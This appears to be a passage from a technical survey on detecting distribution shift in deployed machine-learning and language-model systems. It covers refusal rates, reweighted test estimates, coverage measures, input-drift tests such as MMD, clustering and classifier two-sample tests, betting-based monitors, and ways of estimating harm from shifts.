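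The table combines their English results with the support assistant's shift in traffic. The last column applies the earlier formula for comparing two rates.

| Model | Refuses in-domain | Refuses out-of-domain | Overall, reference | Overall, current | Queries needed per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 99.9% | 28.3% | 63.4% | about 30 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 0.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 13.0% | about 70 |
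| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 32.8% | 35.1% | 32.8% | 33.9% | about 29,000 |

Llama-3.1 answers three quarters of the exam questions, so it is poor at filtering out-of-domain questions, but the shift would be easy to detect because the model almost never refuses a legitimate question. Phi-4-mini refuses more of the exam questions, but it also refuses a third of the legitimate ones, so its refusal rate barely changes when the inputs shift. In Chinese and Hindi, the two refusal rates for Phi-4-mini are also less than five percentage points apart. This is close to the cancellation in the support assistant example, but with measured rates instead of chosen numbers.

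The figures are averages over all 21 assistants, so any one assistant could behave differently. Exam questions are also easy to recognize as off-topic. A request for legal advice that starts with a complaint about a parcel would be harder to recognize, and models might refuse it less often.

Training can make a model's difficulties more visible. Arora and colleagues added a third outcome, abstaining, to the usual two of success and failure. If abstaining earns a partial reward c, it has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is below c. In practice, this scheme sometimes produced models that always abstained, so they changed the training objective to keep pushing the model to succeed.

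On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the resulting model made errors 79.1% of the time in its boldest setting and 8.9% in its most cautious one. The two settings differ only in a sentence added to the prompt, such as an instruction to "avoid guessing". The success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower in the cautious setting, so the model must have abstained on at least 73% of the problems in that setting. If an operator's traffic moved from easy problems to ones like these, abstentions would rise sharply in the cautious setting, but the model would mostly keep producing answers in the bold one.

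A classifier can similarly have an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds one and proves that it gets more probability than the original classes on inputs far from the training data. If such inputs arrived, the share assigned to the extra class would rise.

Some failures are visible without any such preparation. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), a fine-tuned language model broke off about one in three short stories too early and consistently wrote jokes without a punchline, while the original model did neither. If users of such a model started asking for fiction, a monitor that tracked reply length or checked for complete endings would have a good chance of detecting the change.

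### Carrying test results over to new inputs

Operators usually have a test result from before deployment, but it is an average over the test inputs. The support company never tested out-of-domain queries. If half the test queries were routine and half were complex, the assistant answered 60% of them and got 6.5% wrong. Those figures were correct for the test queries, but the live error rate is now 23%. The company has no apparent reason to suspect this, because the live answer rate is still 60%.

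When the new inputs do occur in the test set, the company can reweight the results:

R(q) = Σₓ p(x) [q(x)/p(x)] ℓ(x)

where p(x) now stands for the shares in the test set. Suppose the test had 1,000 queries in the same proportions as the reference traffic, and 20 of them were out-of-domain. Each of those 20 would then count 25 times. If the assistant got eight of them wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its out-of-domain error rate would run from about 22% to 61%, and the estimate for the whole current traffic from about 14% to 34%. That is imprecise, but it would be enough to show that the old 7% no longer holds.

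*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) sets out the two assumptions behind this calculation. The first is overlap, which means every input that can occur now could also have occurred in the old data. The company's real test set fails this condition because p(x) is zero for out-of-domain queries, so the ratio q(x)/p(x) is undefined.

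The second assumption is that the average loss on a given input has not changed. The company can't check this for inputs it never tested. Its reference data contain no correct answers to legal questions, so it has no old p(y|x) to compare with the new one. People may have good outside reasons to think the correct answers are the same as before, but the company can't use the reference data to confirm this, or to confirm that the assistant's error rate carries over to legal questions.

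The second assumption can fail even for inputs that look familiar. Suppose customers ask an online shop whether they can still return a lamp after 20 days, and the right answer depends on their country, which they don't mention. If the shop expands abroad, the same question may need a different answer. Lin and colleagues call this missing information an omitted variable. A variable can also be omitted if it is in the text but not in the numerical representation used to calculate the weights.

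They derive an upper limit on the resulting error in the estimate. The operator can calculate part of this limit from data, including the root mean square of the weights, which is 1 without a shift and about 3.6 in the assistant's case. The rest depends on how strongly the omitted variables are related to the loss and to the shift, and the operator has to assume the strength of those relationships.

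A test score can also depend on features that new inputs lack. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks of questions about images, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, mostly by using clues in the questions. A small text-only model trained on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays beat the radiologists on a held-out test. A hospital whose staff phrase their questions differently could not rely on such a score, even if its X-rays were much like those in the benchmark.

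### Measuring thin coverage

Coverage is rarely all or nothing. A test set may contain one or two examples of a kind of input, too few for a useful error rate. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measure how much of the traffic is in this position. With N(x) as the number of examples of kind x in a sample of n, they define

B(τ) = Σₓ p(x) · 1{N(x) < τ}

where the last factor is 1 if there are fewer than τ examples and 0 otherwise. B(τ) is therefore the probability that an input belongs to a kind with fewer than τ examples in the sample.

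For τ = 1, this is the share of traffic that belongs to kinds the sample does not contain. The classical Good–Turing method estimates this share as f₁/n, where n is the number of examples in the sample and f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. This works because, if one removes each example in turn and checks whether its kind occurs among the rest, the kind is missing only for the f₁ examples that were the only ones of their kind. If 60 topics occur only once among 1,000 support queries, about 6% of further queries should be on topics that the sample lacks.

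Overall accuracy then splits into two parts:

accuracy = [1 − B(τ)] × (accuracy on well-covered kinds) + B(τ) × (accuracy on thinly covered kinds)

If B(τ) = 0.3 and accuracy on the well-covered kinds is 95%, overall accuracy could be between 66.5% and 96.5%, and the test data do little to narrow that range.

Pal and colleagues applied the measure to recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors and to 275 hospital admissions. In both cases, about 95% of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. They take the agreement as a sign that thin coverage is a general property of deployed systems, but the figure depends heavily on how finely one divides the data. The sensor data have 1,674 recordings of 12 activities, or about 140 per activity. They become thin only when each combination of activity, sensor angle and intensity counts as its own kind. The hospital kinds are diagnosis codes,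 and 275 patients can't provide five examples of very many codes. (For these results, Pal and colleagues used the observed frequencies in place of p(x). A Good–Turing estimate would also include kinds with exactly five examples, so it could only be higher.)

The method assumes that the sample comes from the traffic the model will handle. It can show that an operator has tested too few of the rare requests already in that traffic, but it can't predict what new users will ask if they arrive after the operator takes the sample. The travel company's chatbot came to answer questions about tax returns because a new group of users arrived in this way.

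### Natural shifts in user prompts

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) measures the effect of real changes in users' prompts using WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. Its method, LENS, compares prompts from different periods, from nine cities or regions, and from eight groups of users defined by how early they started and how often they wrote. This gives 192 pairs, each with an old group that supplies training data and a new group that supplies test prompts.

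For each combination, Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned one copy of a model on the old group's prompts and another on the new group's, with WildChat's responses as the target. Both copies then answered 100 further prompts from the new group, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better. The researchers repeated this with Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3 8B. They also measured how much the two groups' prompts differed, mainly with MAUVE, which compares how two sets of texts are spread across clusters of similar content. MAUVE is near 1 for similar sets, and random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96.

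| What differs | MAUVE | Old-group model loses | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum report an "average loss" of 73%, meaning that the old-group model lost an average of 73% of its comparisons with a model trained for the new group. This figure doesn't measure a drop in accuracy or compare a model's replies to new users with its replies to old ones.

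A larger shift did not always mean more harm. Measured by MAUVE, the prompts differed more between periods than between user groups, but the loss rate between periods was half as high. One likely reason is that the competing copy in the time comparisons had trained on data from all months up to the test month, so much of the two copies' training data was of the same kind. Within the time comparisons, both the shift and the loss rate tended to grow with the gap in months. The results for user groups and locations are surprisingly one-sided for copies of the same model that differ only in several thousand fine-tuning examples, and they need to be replicated before anyone relies on their size.

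Seegmiller and Preum measured shift in the prompts but not in the distribution of the models' outputs. Their results are evidence that a change in users can do harm, but not that an output monitor would have missed it. Some of the changes in the prompts would probably have affected the replies. In the examples they examined by hand, later prompts were longer and more often demanded a particular format, and one prompt from Paris was in French, although they had selected the data for English.

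## How input distributions are monitored directly

An operator who compares the inputs themselves avoids everything that the response mapping hides. As the chain rule showed, inputs and outputs together diverge exactly as much as the inputs alone while the model is frozen. The same holds for each single observation, because K cancels in the ratio of its current and reference probabilities:

q(x, ŷ) / p(x, ŷ) = q(x) / p(x)

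This ratio measures how strongly one observation indicates that the traffic has changed, so once x is known, ŷ adds no further evidence of a shift. A complete record of the inputs therefore contains all the evidence of a shift, even when the outputs contain none.

The argument requires x to include everything that affects the response. For a language model, that means the earlier turns of the conversation, the retrieved documents and the tool results, as well as the latest message. Monitoring only the prompts can miss the drift in retrieval, tools and refusal policies that *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* describes. The separation is also imperfect because users react to the answers they get, so a model update can change what they write next and may set off an input monitor.

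A complete record is also hard to use. Long prompts rarely repeat word for word, so any two weeks of traffic share few prompts even if the input distribution hasn't changed. Practical input monitors therefore compute a simpler representation of each input, φ(x), and compare the distribution of φ(x) between periods. But φ, like K, can map different input distributions to the same distribution, so these monitors can also miss shifts.

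### Testing one feature at a time

When the inputs are rows in a table, such as a lender's applications, the simplest method is to test each column separately. The operator compares a reference sample with a current window, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each numerical column and a chi-squared test for each categorical one. An alarm sounds if any p-value is below the Bonferroni-corrected threshold, which is 0.1% for 50 columns and a 5% target false-alarm rate.

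Seldon's *Drift Detection*, a guide to the company's Alibi Detect software library, warns that this correction is too strict when the columns are related. If all 50 columns were identical, the 50 tests would amount to a single test at the 0.1% level, and the monitor would miss shifts that a test at the 5% level would detect.

When separate tests raise an alarm, they identify the column that changed. However, they can't detect a change in how the columns are related, as with the loan model's two yes/no fields. Mougan and colleagues demonstrated this with two features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The features were independent in the old data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. With 50,000 samples from each period, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detected no difference in either feature (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), because each feature on its own had the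 same distribution as before.

Mougan and colleagues also trained a model on a target equal to the product of the two features plus a little noise. For each prediction, they computed *Shapley values*, which assign each feature a share of the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. The distributions of these values differed between the periods, with p-values of about 10⁻¹⁵³ and 10⁻¹⁴⁸.

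If a model multiplies two independent features with mean zero, the Shapley value of each feature is half the product, x₁x₂/2. The product averages 0 in the old data and 0.2 in the new, so each Shapley value responds to the correlation even though neither feature's own distribution changes. The prediction is also close to x₁x₂, so an output monitor would have detected this shift too.

A joint test on the inputs could also detect the shift. Comparing the correlation in the two samples would show a difference of about 30 standard errors. Mougan and colleagues' summary lists joint input tests and tests on predictions among the methods that detect this kind of shift. The experiment is therefore evidence against testing each feature separately, but not against input monitoring in general.

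### Comparing whole samples

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), the statistic behind the kernel tests in the image experiments, compares all the features together. It uses a kernel k(a, b), a number that is large when inputs a and b are similar. If x and x′ are two independent draws from the current inputs, and z and z′ two from the reference inputs, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(x, z)]

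where E stands for the average. The first two terms are the average similarity within each period, and the last subtracts the similarity between periods. If the periods have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

If the kernel is 1 for two queries of the same kind and 0 otherwise, the formula becomes Σₓ [q(x) − p(x)]². For the support assistant's shift, this is 0.24² + 0.24² + 0.48² ≈ 0.35 on the inputs and zero on the outputs.

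For numerical inputs the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two points, and σ sets how far apart they can be and still count as similar. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. (A kernel that merely multiplies the two points together would compare only their averages, and would miss the change in correlation.)

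To decide whether an MMD value is large enough to raise an alarm, the operator pools the two samples, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and computes MMD again. After a thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave an MMD at least as large as the original. This takes a lot of computation, since two samples of 1,000 inputs each contain about two million pairs.

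An operator can also train the kernel, or the representation φ, to make differences easier to find. Seldon advises using separate data for this. A representation that fits the reference sample too closely will make any new data look different and cause false alarms.

### Turning prompts into something comparable

None of these tests works well on raw text, because two prompts can ask for the same thing in different words. Operators therefore use a language model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings. Seldon notes that, strictly speaking, comparing embeddings no longer tests for a shift in the inputs, because the embedding model's training affects which changes are visible.

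An operator can run an MMD test on the embeddings or sort them into groups. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, use groups, in four steps:

1. Embed the reference texts and divide them into clusters with *k-means*, an algorithm that places a fixed number of centres so that the texts lie close to them.
2. Record the share of reference texts in each cluster.
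3. Embed each new text and assign it to the nearest centre.
4. At regular intervals, compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new shares and raise an alert if it exceeds a threshold.

Gupta and colleagues tried six ways of computing the embeddings on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. Word2Vec, an older method based on individual words, responded weakly to shifts. Two models from OpenAI and one from Google responded well, though none of the three was consistently the best. More clusters made the divergence more sensitive, but the improvement levelled off between six and ten.

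One such system monitored queries to the search bar of an online design platform. It took 500,000 queries as a reference, then computed each day's divergence from them for two and a half months, covering 1.3 million queries. In the fifth week the divergence rose and stayed high. Most of the increase came from one cluster, which contained gibberish and queries in languages other than English. The cause was a change in how the platform's data pipeline processed such queries.

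This is useful evidence that the method can find a real fault and that the clusters help explain it. But it is one case, and most of the team worked for the company selling the system. They do not report how many false alarms it raised. They also do not say whether the search results changed at the same time, so it is unclear whether an output monitor would also have found the fault.

Clustering can also miss a shift, because step 3 assigns every text to one of the existing clusters, however far the text is from all of them. If travellers start asking a booking chatbot about their tax returns, each question is counted under the travel topic it most resembles. The shift is visible if these questions all land in one cluster and make it grow, but if they spread over the clusters in the usual proportions, the divergence stays at zero.

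### Training a classifier to tell old inputs from new

The operator can also train a classifier on an equal mix of reference and current inputs to guess which period each came from. This method doesn't require choosing a kernel or clusters in advance. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can be right more than half the time on average. Accuracy reliably above 50% on inputs the classifier has not trained on is therefore evidence of a shift.

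The usual procedure sets aside some inputs to measure the classifier's accuracy, which leaves fewer for training. Jang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, use every input for both training and measurement. At each step, their method takes one new input and one random reference input, and the classifier predicts the source of each. The method records whether the predictions were right before it trains the classifier on these two inputs. The measured accuracy remains fair because the classifier is never tested on inputs it has already trained on.

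The method then computes a confidence interval for the accuracy over a recent window and raises an alarm if the interval excludes 50%. With 100 inputs from each side and a 1% significance level, this happens when at least 119 of the 200 guesses are right.

Jang and colleagues tested this on photographs of dogs. The reference images showed 60 breeds and the shifted ones another 60. A pet-shop app that labels every photograph as "dog" or "cat" could have nearly the same outputs before and after such a shift. The classifier worked from 2,048 numbers per image, which came from a standard network. The table shows how many inputs each method needed, from the start of the shift, to detect it in at least 80% of runs:

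| Method | Sudden shift | Gradual increase | Increase, then decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess first, then train | 190 | 620 | 310 |
| Half of the inputs set aside | 720 | not reached | not reached |
| MMD with a trained kernel | 180 | 790 | not reached |

The trained kernel detected the sudden shift slightly faster, but its false alarm rate was between 1.7% and 3.4%, above the intended 1%. The other two methods stayed below 1%.

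Whether the classifier detects a shift depends on what it can learn. A logistic regression on Mougan and colleagues' two features would do no better than chance, because it uses only a weighted sum of them, and the average of any such sum is zero in both periods. Detecting the shift would require adding the product of the features as an input or using a more flexible model.

### Checking inputs one by one

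The methods above need a sample of inputs before they can raise an alarm. An operator can instead compare each input with the reference data and hold back an unfamiliar one before anyone acts on the model's answer. Some early methods of this kind, which Rabanser and colleagues mention, use the classifier's highest probability and so depend on the output. Others measure the distance between the input's embedding and those of the reference data.

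Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, use distances to monitor models that decide whether a recording is genuine or synthetic speech. They take the detector's embedding z, 1,024 numbers from just before its final decision, and compute its *Mahalanobis distance* from the genuine recordings in the training data:

d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

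Here μ is the average of those recordings' embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the embeddings vary together. If each embedding were a single number, the formula would give its distance from the average in standard deviations. The same method gives a second distance, from the deepfakes in the training data.

A recording counts as close to a group if its distance to that group is below the 95th percentile of the group's own distances. If the recording is close to only one group, the system accepts the detector's decision automatically. If it is close to both or neither, a person reviews it.

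Prokeš and colleagues tested four detectors, two trained on the ASVspoof 2019 benchmark and two on the newer ASVspoof 5. Four of their results show how differently the monitor can behave. AASIST and MHFA are two detector designs:

| Detector and training data | Test data | Sent for review | Deepfakes accepted, without monitor | Deepfakes accepted, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 2019 | 99.7% | 59.43% | 0.15% |
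| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 5 | 78.0% | 32.28% | 0.02% |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2019 | 21.0% | 5.49% | 0.22% |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | 20.3% | 0.05% | 0.00% |

The monitor sent almost every recording to a person for review, so the drop from 59.43% to 0.15% is less impressive than it looks. The third row is better evidence, because there the monitor prevented 96% of the false acceptances while sending about a fifth of the recordings for review.

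The last two rows show a shift that an operator tracking only the review rate would have missed. When the MHFA detector moved from its own benchmark to the newer one, its *equal error rate* (the error rate at the threshold where it accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine recordings) rose from 1.37% to 17.47%. Yet the share of recordings sent for review barely changed. Prokeš and colleagues' plot of the embeddings suggests that this happened because many of the new genuine recordings fell in the region of familiar deepfakes, where the system accepts the detector's decision without review.

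If a shift only changes the proportions of familiar inputs, checks on single inputs miss it, as did the input monitor in Saeed and colleagues' experiments.

### Watching a continuous stream

A deployed monitor repeats its test many times, which raises the chance of a false alarm. A daily test at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the tests are independent. Overlapping windows make the overall rate harder to calculate, because consecutive tests share most of their data. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020) proposed a sequential procedure for network embeddings that controls the false alarm rate across repeated tests.

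The 1% false-alarm limit in Jang and colleagues' method applies to each check, not to the whole stream. They chose this because a limit on the whole stream would make late shifts harder to detect. A common alternative is to control the average time until a false alarm. In Seldon's software, the operator chooses this average, and the program finds a matching threshold by simulation. The simulation ideally uses about ten times as many reference inputs as the average number of inputs between false alarms, so 100,000 for an average of one false alarm per 10,000 inputs.

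Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, need far fewer. Their method treats monitoring as a gambling game against the claim that nothing has changed. Before each new input Xₜ arrives, the program uses past data to choose a scoring function fₜ that it expects to be higher after a shift. For restaurant reviews, for example, the score could be the estimated probability that a review mentions the atmosphere. The return on the bet is the new input's score minus the average score in a small calibration set from before the shift:

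rₜ = fₜ(Xₜ) − average of fₜ over the calibration set

The program's wealth starts at M₀ = 0. At each step it receives one new unit of money and bets a fraction λ of everything it has, so its wealth becomes

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ)

The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/α. If nothing has changed and the calibration average is accurate, the expected return is zero, so the wealth grows on average only by the unit added at each step. It therefore takes at least 1/α steps on average to reach that level. A unit is added at each step because nobody knows when a shift will begin, and a program with only its initial money might lose most of it before then.

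Suppose the limit is 1,000 and λ is 0.5, the value Zhou and colleagues used. If every return were zero, the wealth would reach 1,000 after 1,000 inputs. If a shift raised every return to 0.4, the wealth would grow by 20% with each input and pass 1,000 after 29 inputs. Real returns vary, so detection would usually take somewhat longer.

The program can change its scoring function at every step and still control false alarms, as long as it doesn't use the new input or the calibration set to choose the function. This is the main improvement over monitors that fix in advance what to measure. One version trains a classifier on embeddings. Another has a language model propose yes/no questions about the inputs and tracks the answers.

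Zhou and colleagues tested the method on two artificial shifts in real data. In one, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. In the other, which used photographs of birds, either the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% or the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. The version with yes/no questions was the fastest on the reviews and one of the two fastest on the birds. It usually found the feature that had changed or a closely related one. On the reviews, it outperformed a fixed monitor that had a description of the true shift from the start.

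A third test used medical notes drafted by an AI system at a San Francisco hospital, along with the doctors' edits, from before and after a model update. The adaptive monitors again detected the change faster than the fixed ones. Because these data are outputs and edits rather than inputs, the test supports the statistical method but not input monitoring in particular.

The proof of the guarantee assumes independent inputs and a calibration set that grows without limit. Surprisingly, 30 calibration examples were enough in the experiments. If half of the inputs have some feature, a sample of 30 estimates its share with a standard error of nine percentage points, which affects every bet on that feature. An operator with more reference data would be safer using it. Live traffic also violates the independence assumption because related inputs arrive in clusters. Sampling one prompt per user would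 remove the clusters within conversations, but not those that follow an outage.

### Shifts that are invisible in the inputs' representation

If F(s|x) is the probability that input x gets the monitored value s, an input monitor can detect a shift only if

Σₓ F(s|x) [q(x) − p(x)]

differs from zero for at least one s. This is the earlier condition for outputs with F in place of K. It explains why separate tests miss a change in correlation, why clusters miss a new topic that spreads evenly over them, and why review rates can stay the same when new inputs land in familiar regions. A representation can also discard something that the model uses. In that case, the outputs may reveal a shift that the input monitor misses.

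The operator has more freedom in choosing F than K, however, because K has to suit the model's task and F only has to suit the monitoring. The operator can compute several representations of the same prompt and add another when a new concern arises. A shift is invisible to a system with both an input monitor and an output monitor only if the sums for F and K are both zero. For the support assistant, prompt length might not reveal the shift that the answer rate doesn't show, but any representation that separates legal questions from product questions would.

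### Practical objections

Tests on raw pixels often fail with limited data because images have too many dimensions, as Rabanser and colleagues' detection rates showed. This is the oldest objection to input monitoring. But detecting the shift in the dog photographs took only 190 inputs, each represented by 2,048 numbers, because the network that computed those numbers had already learned to describe images. The difficulty is then choosing a representation. Combining several reduces the risk of a poor choice, and Zhou and colleagues' combination of embeddings and yes/no questions was among the fastest methods in every test they ran.

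Direct monitoring needs little storage. At four bytes per number, embeddings of the 500,000 reference queries in Gupta and colleagues' deployment would take up less than a gigabyte. With their cluster method, the operator needs to store only the cluster centres and one count per cluster per day.

Privacy is a harder problem, because prompts can contain medical details or trade secrets. The best solution is again to keep only the counts and to delete each prompt and its embedding after updating them. Keeping the embedding would be unsafe, since Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed prompts exactly from a model's internal states. The operator still has to process each prompt once, and if another company computes the embedding, that company receives the text. Counts alone also do little to explain the cause of an alarm, and Gupta and colleagues found that their users wanted example texts and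 typical words for each cluster. A compromise is to keep a small sample for a short time, with restricted access.

Every alarm also depends on the choice of reference window. Prokeš and colleagues used the training data as the reference. For the two detectors trained on ASVspoof 5, the monitor sent about 80% of that benchmark's own test recordings for review. The speakers and attacks in those recordings differed from those in the training data, and the benchmark also varied the audio compression heavily. A shop that uses June as its reference will get an alarm every December. A moving reference window avoids this, but comparing each week with the last may never trigger an alarm if out-of-domain queries grow by one percentage point a week.

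Operators can compare current inputs with two references. A comparison with the data used to evaluate the model tests whether the evaluation still covers the traffic. A comparison with recent traffic, or with traffic from the same season last year, tests whether something has changed unexpectedly. The first comparison can detect a gradual shift that the second misses. Jang and colleagues' results on gradual shifts suggest this, since their method always compared new images with a fixed reference set.

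## Telling harmful input shifts from harmless ones

A more sensitive input monitor raises more alarms, and most of them may need no action, because inputs change all the time and a good model copes with many of the changes. If one shift in twenty is harmful and a monitor detects every shift, 19 of every 20 alarms are about harmless changes, and an operator who has investigated those 19 may well ignore the next alarm. Solozobov (2026) warns in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, a preprint by an independent researcher, that false alarms erode operators' trust and can lead to needless retraining.

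Rabanser and colleagues found a harmless shift in COIL-100, a set of photographs showing 100 objects from all sides. They drew the reference images from angles between 0° and 175° and the new images from angles between 180° and 355°. Their tests detected a clear difference between the two sets, but none when they shuffled the angles. The classifier was as accurate on the new angles as on the old, so retraining it because of the detected shift would have been wasted effort.

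The size of a shift is a poor guide to the damage it does, because the damage also depends on the model. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, by Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), gives two examples. A database fault that empties a whole group of columns may have little effect on a model's performance, while a short delay in updating a single feature may do real damage.

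An input alarm alone therefore does not justify retraining or withdrawing a model. The alarm is still useful if the operator can check for harm without labeling many inputs. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell old inputs from new, selecting the inputs it classifies as new with the most confidence, and having a person label only those. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the inputs in the sample.

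At the support company from the earlier sections, most queries picked this way would be out-of-domain. If staff checked 20 of them, they would find about eight wrong answers, compared with one or two among 20 ordinary queries. This check measures the error rate on the new kind of input, which can differ greatly from the rate over all traffic. The most unusual-looking inputs may also be harder than other new inputs.

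### Whether steady outputs show that a shift is harmless

Ignoring every input alarm during which the outputs stay steady would save even more work, but it would miss some harmful shifts. The support assistant's error rate, for example, more than tripled while its answer rate stayed at 60%. The COIL-100 case does not support ignoring these alarms, because Rabanser and colleagues used true labels to establish that the shift was harmless.

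Steady outputs guarantee a steady average loss if the loss on each input has the form

ℓ(x) = Σ_ŷ c(ŷ) K(ŷ|x)

where c(ŷ) is a fixed number for each output. The change in average loss is then Σ_ŷ c(ŷ) [q(ŷ) − p(ŷ)], which is zero when the output marginal has not changed. If the guarantee is to cover every invisible shift, this condition is also necessary. The assistant does not meet it, and an operator without labels can't check it, because ℓ depends on the true answers and K does not.

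Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, shows that a model's loss can change even when its scores hardly do. In one experiment, a covariate shift moves the input x steadily from 0 to 2, and the probability that the true label is positive rises from 73% to 99%. Landers trained the model so that its score barely responds to x, but its average loss still varied over time.

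In that experiment the loss probably fell, because the labels became easier to predict. If the score stays at the value that was right at x = 0, the loss falls from about 0.58 to 0.32. If the probability of a positive label had instead dropped from 73% to 27%, the loss would have risen from 0.58 to 1.04 with the same unchanged score.

Steady outputs can still be evidence that a shift is harmless, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often harmful shifts of that kind change the outputs. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested several monitors on shifts known to make a model worse. One was the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a later set of similar photographs collected in a subtly different way. With 50 images and a 10% significance level, a test on the model's outputs raised an alarm in 12% of trials. It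 therefore raised no alarm in 88% of trials under a harmful shift, compared with about 90% under no shift, so the absence of an alarm was almost no evidence that the shift was harmless.

On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, the same kind of test detected the harmful shift 87% of the time. If the test raised no alarm there, the odds of such a shift would fall to about a seventh of their earlier value. An operator who faces a new kind of shift doesn't know which of these two cases it resembles.

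### Estimating harm from disagreement

Nguyen and colleagues propose a monitor called D3M, which needs no labels after deployment. Its idea is that several models can fit the old data equally well and still disagree on new inputs, and that such disagreement is a sign that the deployed model may be wrong. D3M has four steps:

1. Train the model so that its last layer produces a range of plausible class scores for each input. The average over this range gives the model's ordinary prediction.
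2. Take a sample of unlabelled reference inputs and repeatedly draw alternative labels for them from the plausible scores. For each draw, compute the share of inputs whose alternative label differs from the ordinary prediction, and keep the largest share.
3. Repeat step 2 on many reference samples to find the normal range of this largest share.
4. Compute the same number for a sample of current inputs, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a high percentile of the normal range, such as the 90th.

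The table shows how often three of the monitors detected harmful shifts with 50 inputs:

| Data | Test on outputs | Kernel test on inputs | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from different hospitals | 46% | 27% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12% | 5% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 87% | 69% | 99% |

Other methods sometimes detected more shifts than D3M. On the heart data, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new detected 98% of the shifts, while D3M's detection rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. On CIFAR-10.1, an older disagreement method detected 83%, but it needs the training data and further training during deployment.

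D3M must also avoid raising alarms when a shift is harmless. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days, then applied it to records from later six-month periods. The patients and treatments changed, particularly during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the model's performance hardly dropped, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with increasing numbers of older patients. In that test, performance dropped and all the methods detected the shift.

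The theory behind D3M assumes that the right answers haven't changed. If the deployed model's error then rises, it must disagree more than before with at least one alternative that fits the old data, namely the correct one (provided that the type of model can represent it). But more disagreement doesn't always mean more error, because the deployed model may still be right and the alternative wrong. Nguyen and colleagues' proof that error rises with disagreement covers only cases in which disagreement rises by at least twice an upper bound on the total variation between the old and new inputs. No real shift meets this condition, because disagreement can't rise by more than the total variation itself.

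D3M can also miss harmful shifts. It draws the alternative labels at random from the model's probabilities, so the disagreement rate mainly reflects how much probability the model gives to answers other than its first choice. A model that is confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs, as in the result by Hein and colleagues, would produce little disagreement. The theory also shows that if the alternatives already disagreed strongly with the model on the old data, even the idealized version may detect a harmful shift hardly more often than it raises false alarms.

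### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

A method with access to some true labels can measure the loss itself. The simplest version has people check a random sample of current answers, but labels are expensive and a small sample gives an imprecise estimate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add labels from a second model and use the human ones to correct its mistakes:

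estimated loss = (machine-judged loss on unlabelled inputs) + (true loss − machine-judged loss on labelled inputs)

Suppose the support company uses a second model to grade 3,000 answers, and it marks 18% as wrong. Staff check another 100 and find 23 wrong, while the second model marks 17 of the same 100 as wrong. The estimated error rate is 18% + (23% − 17%) = 24%. If the second model's labels match the staff's on 90 of the 100 answers, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 4.2 from the human labels alone. Without the second model, the company would need about 175 human labels for the same precision.

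The estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the second model is, because the term in brackets removes that model's bias. A bad second model makes the estimate noisier, so the method can give the machine labels less weight when they have recently matched the human labels poorly.

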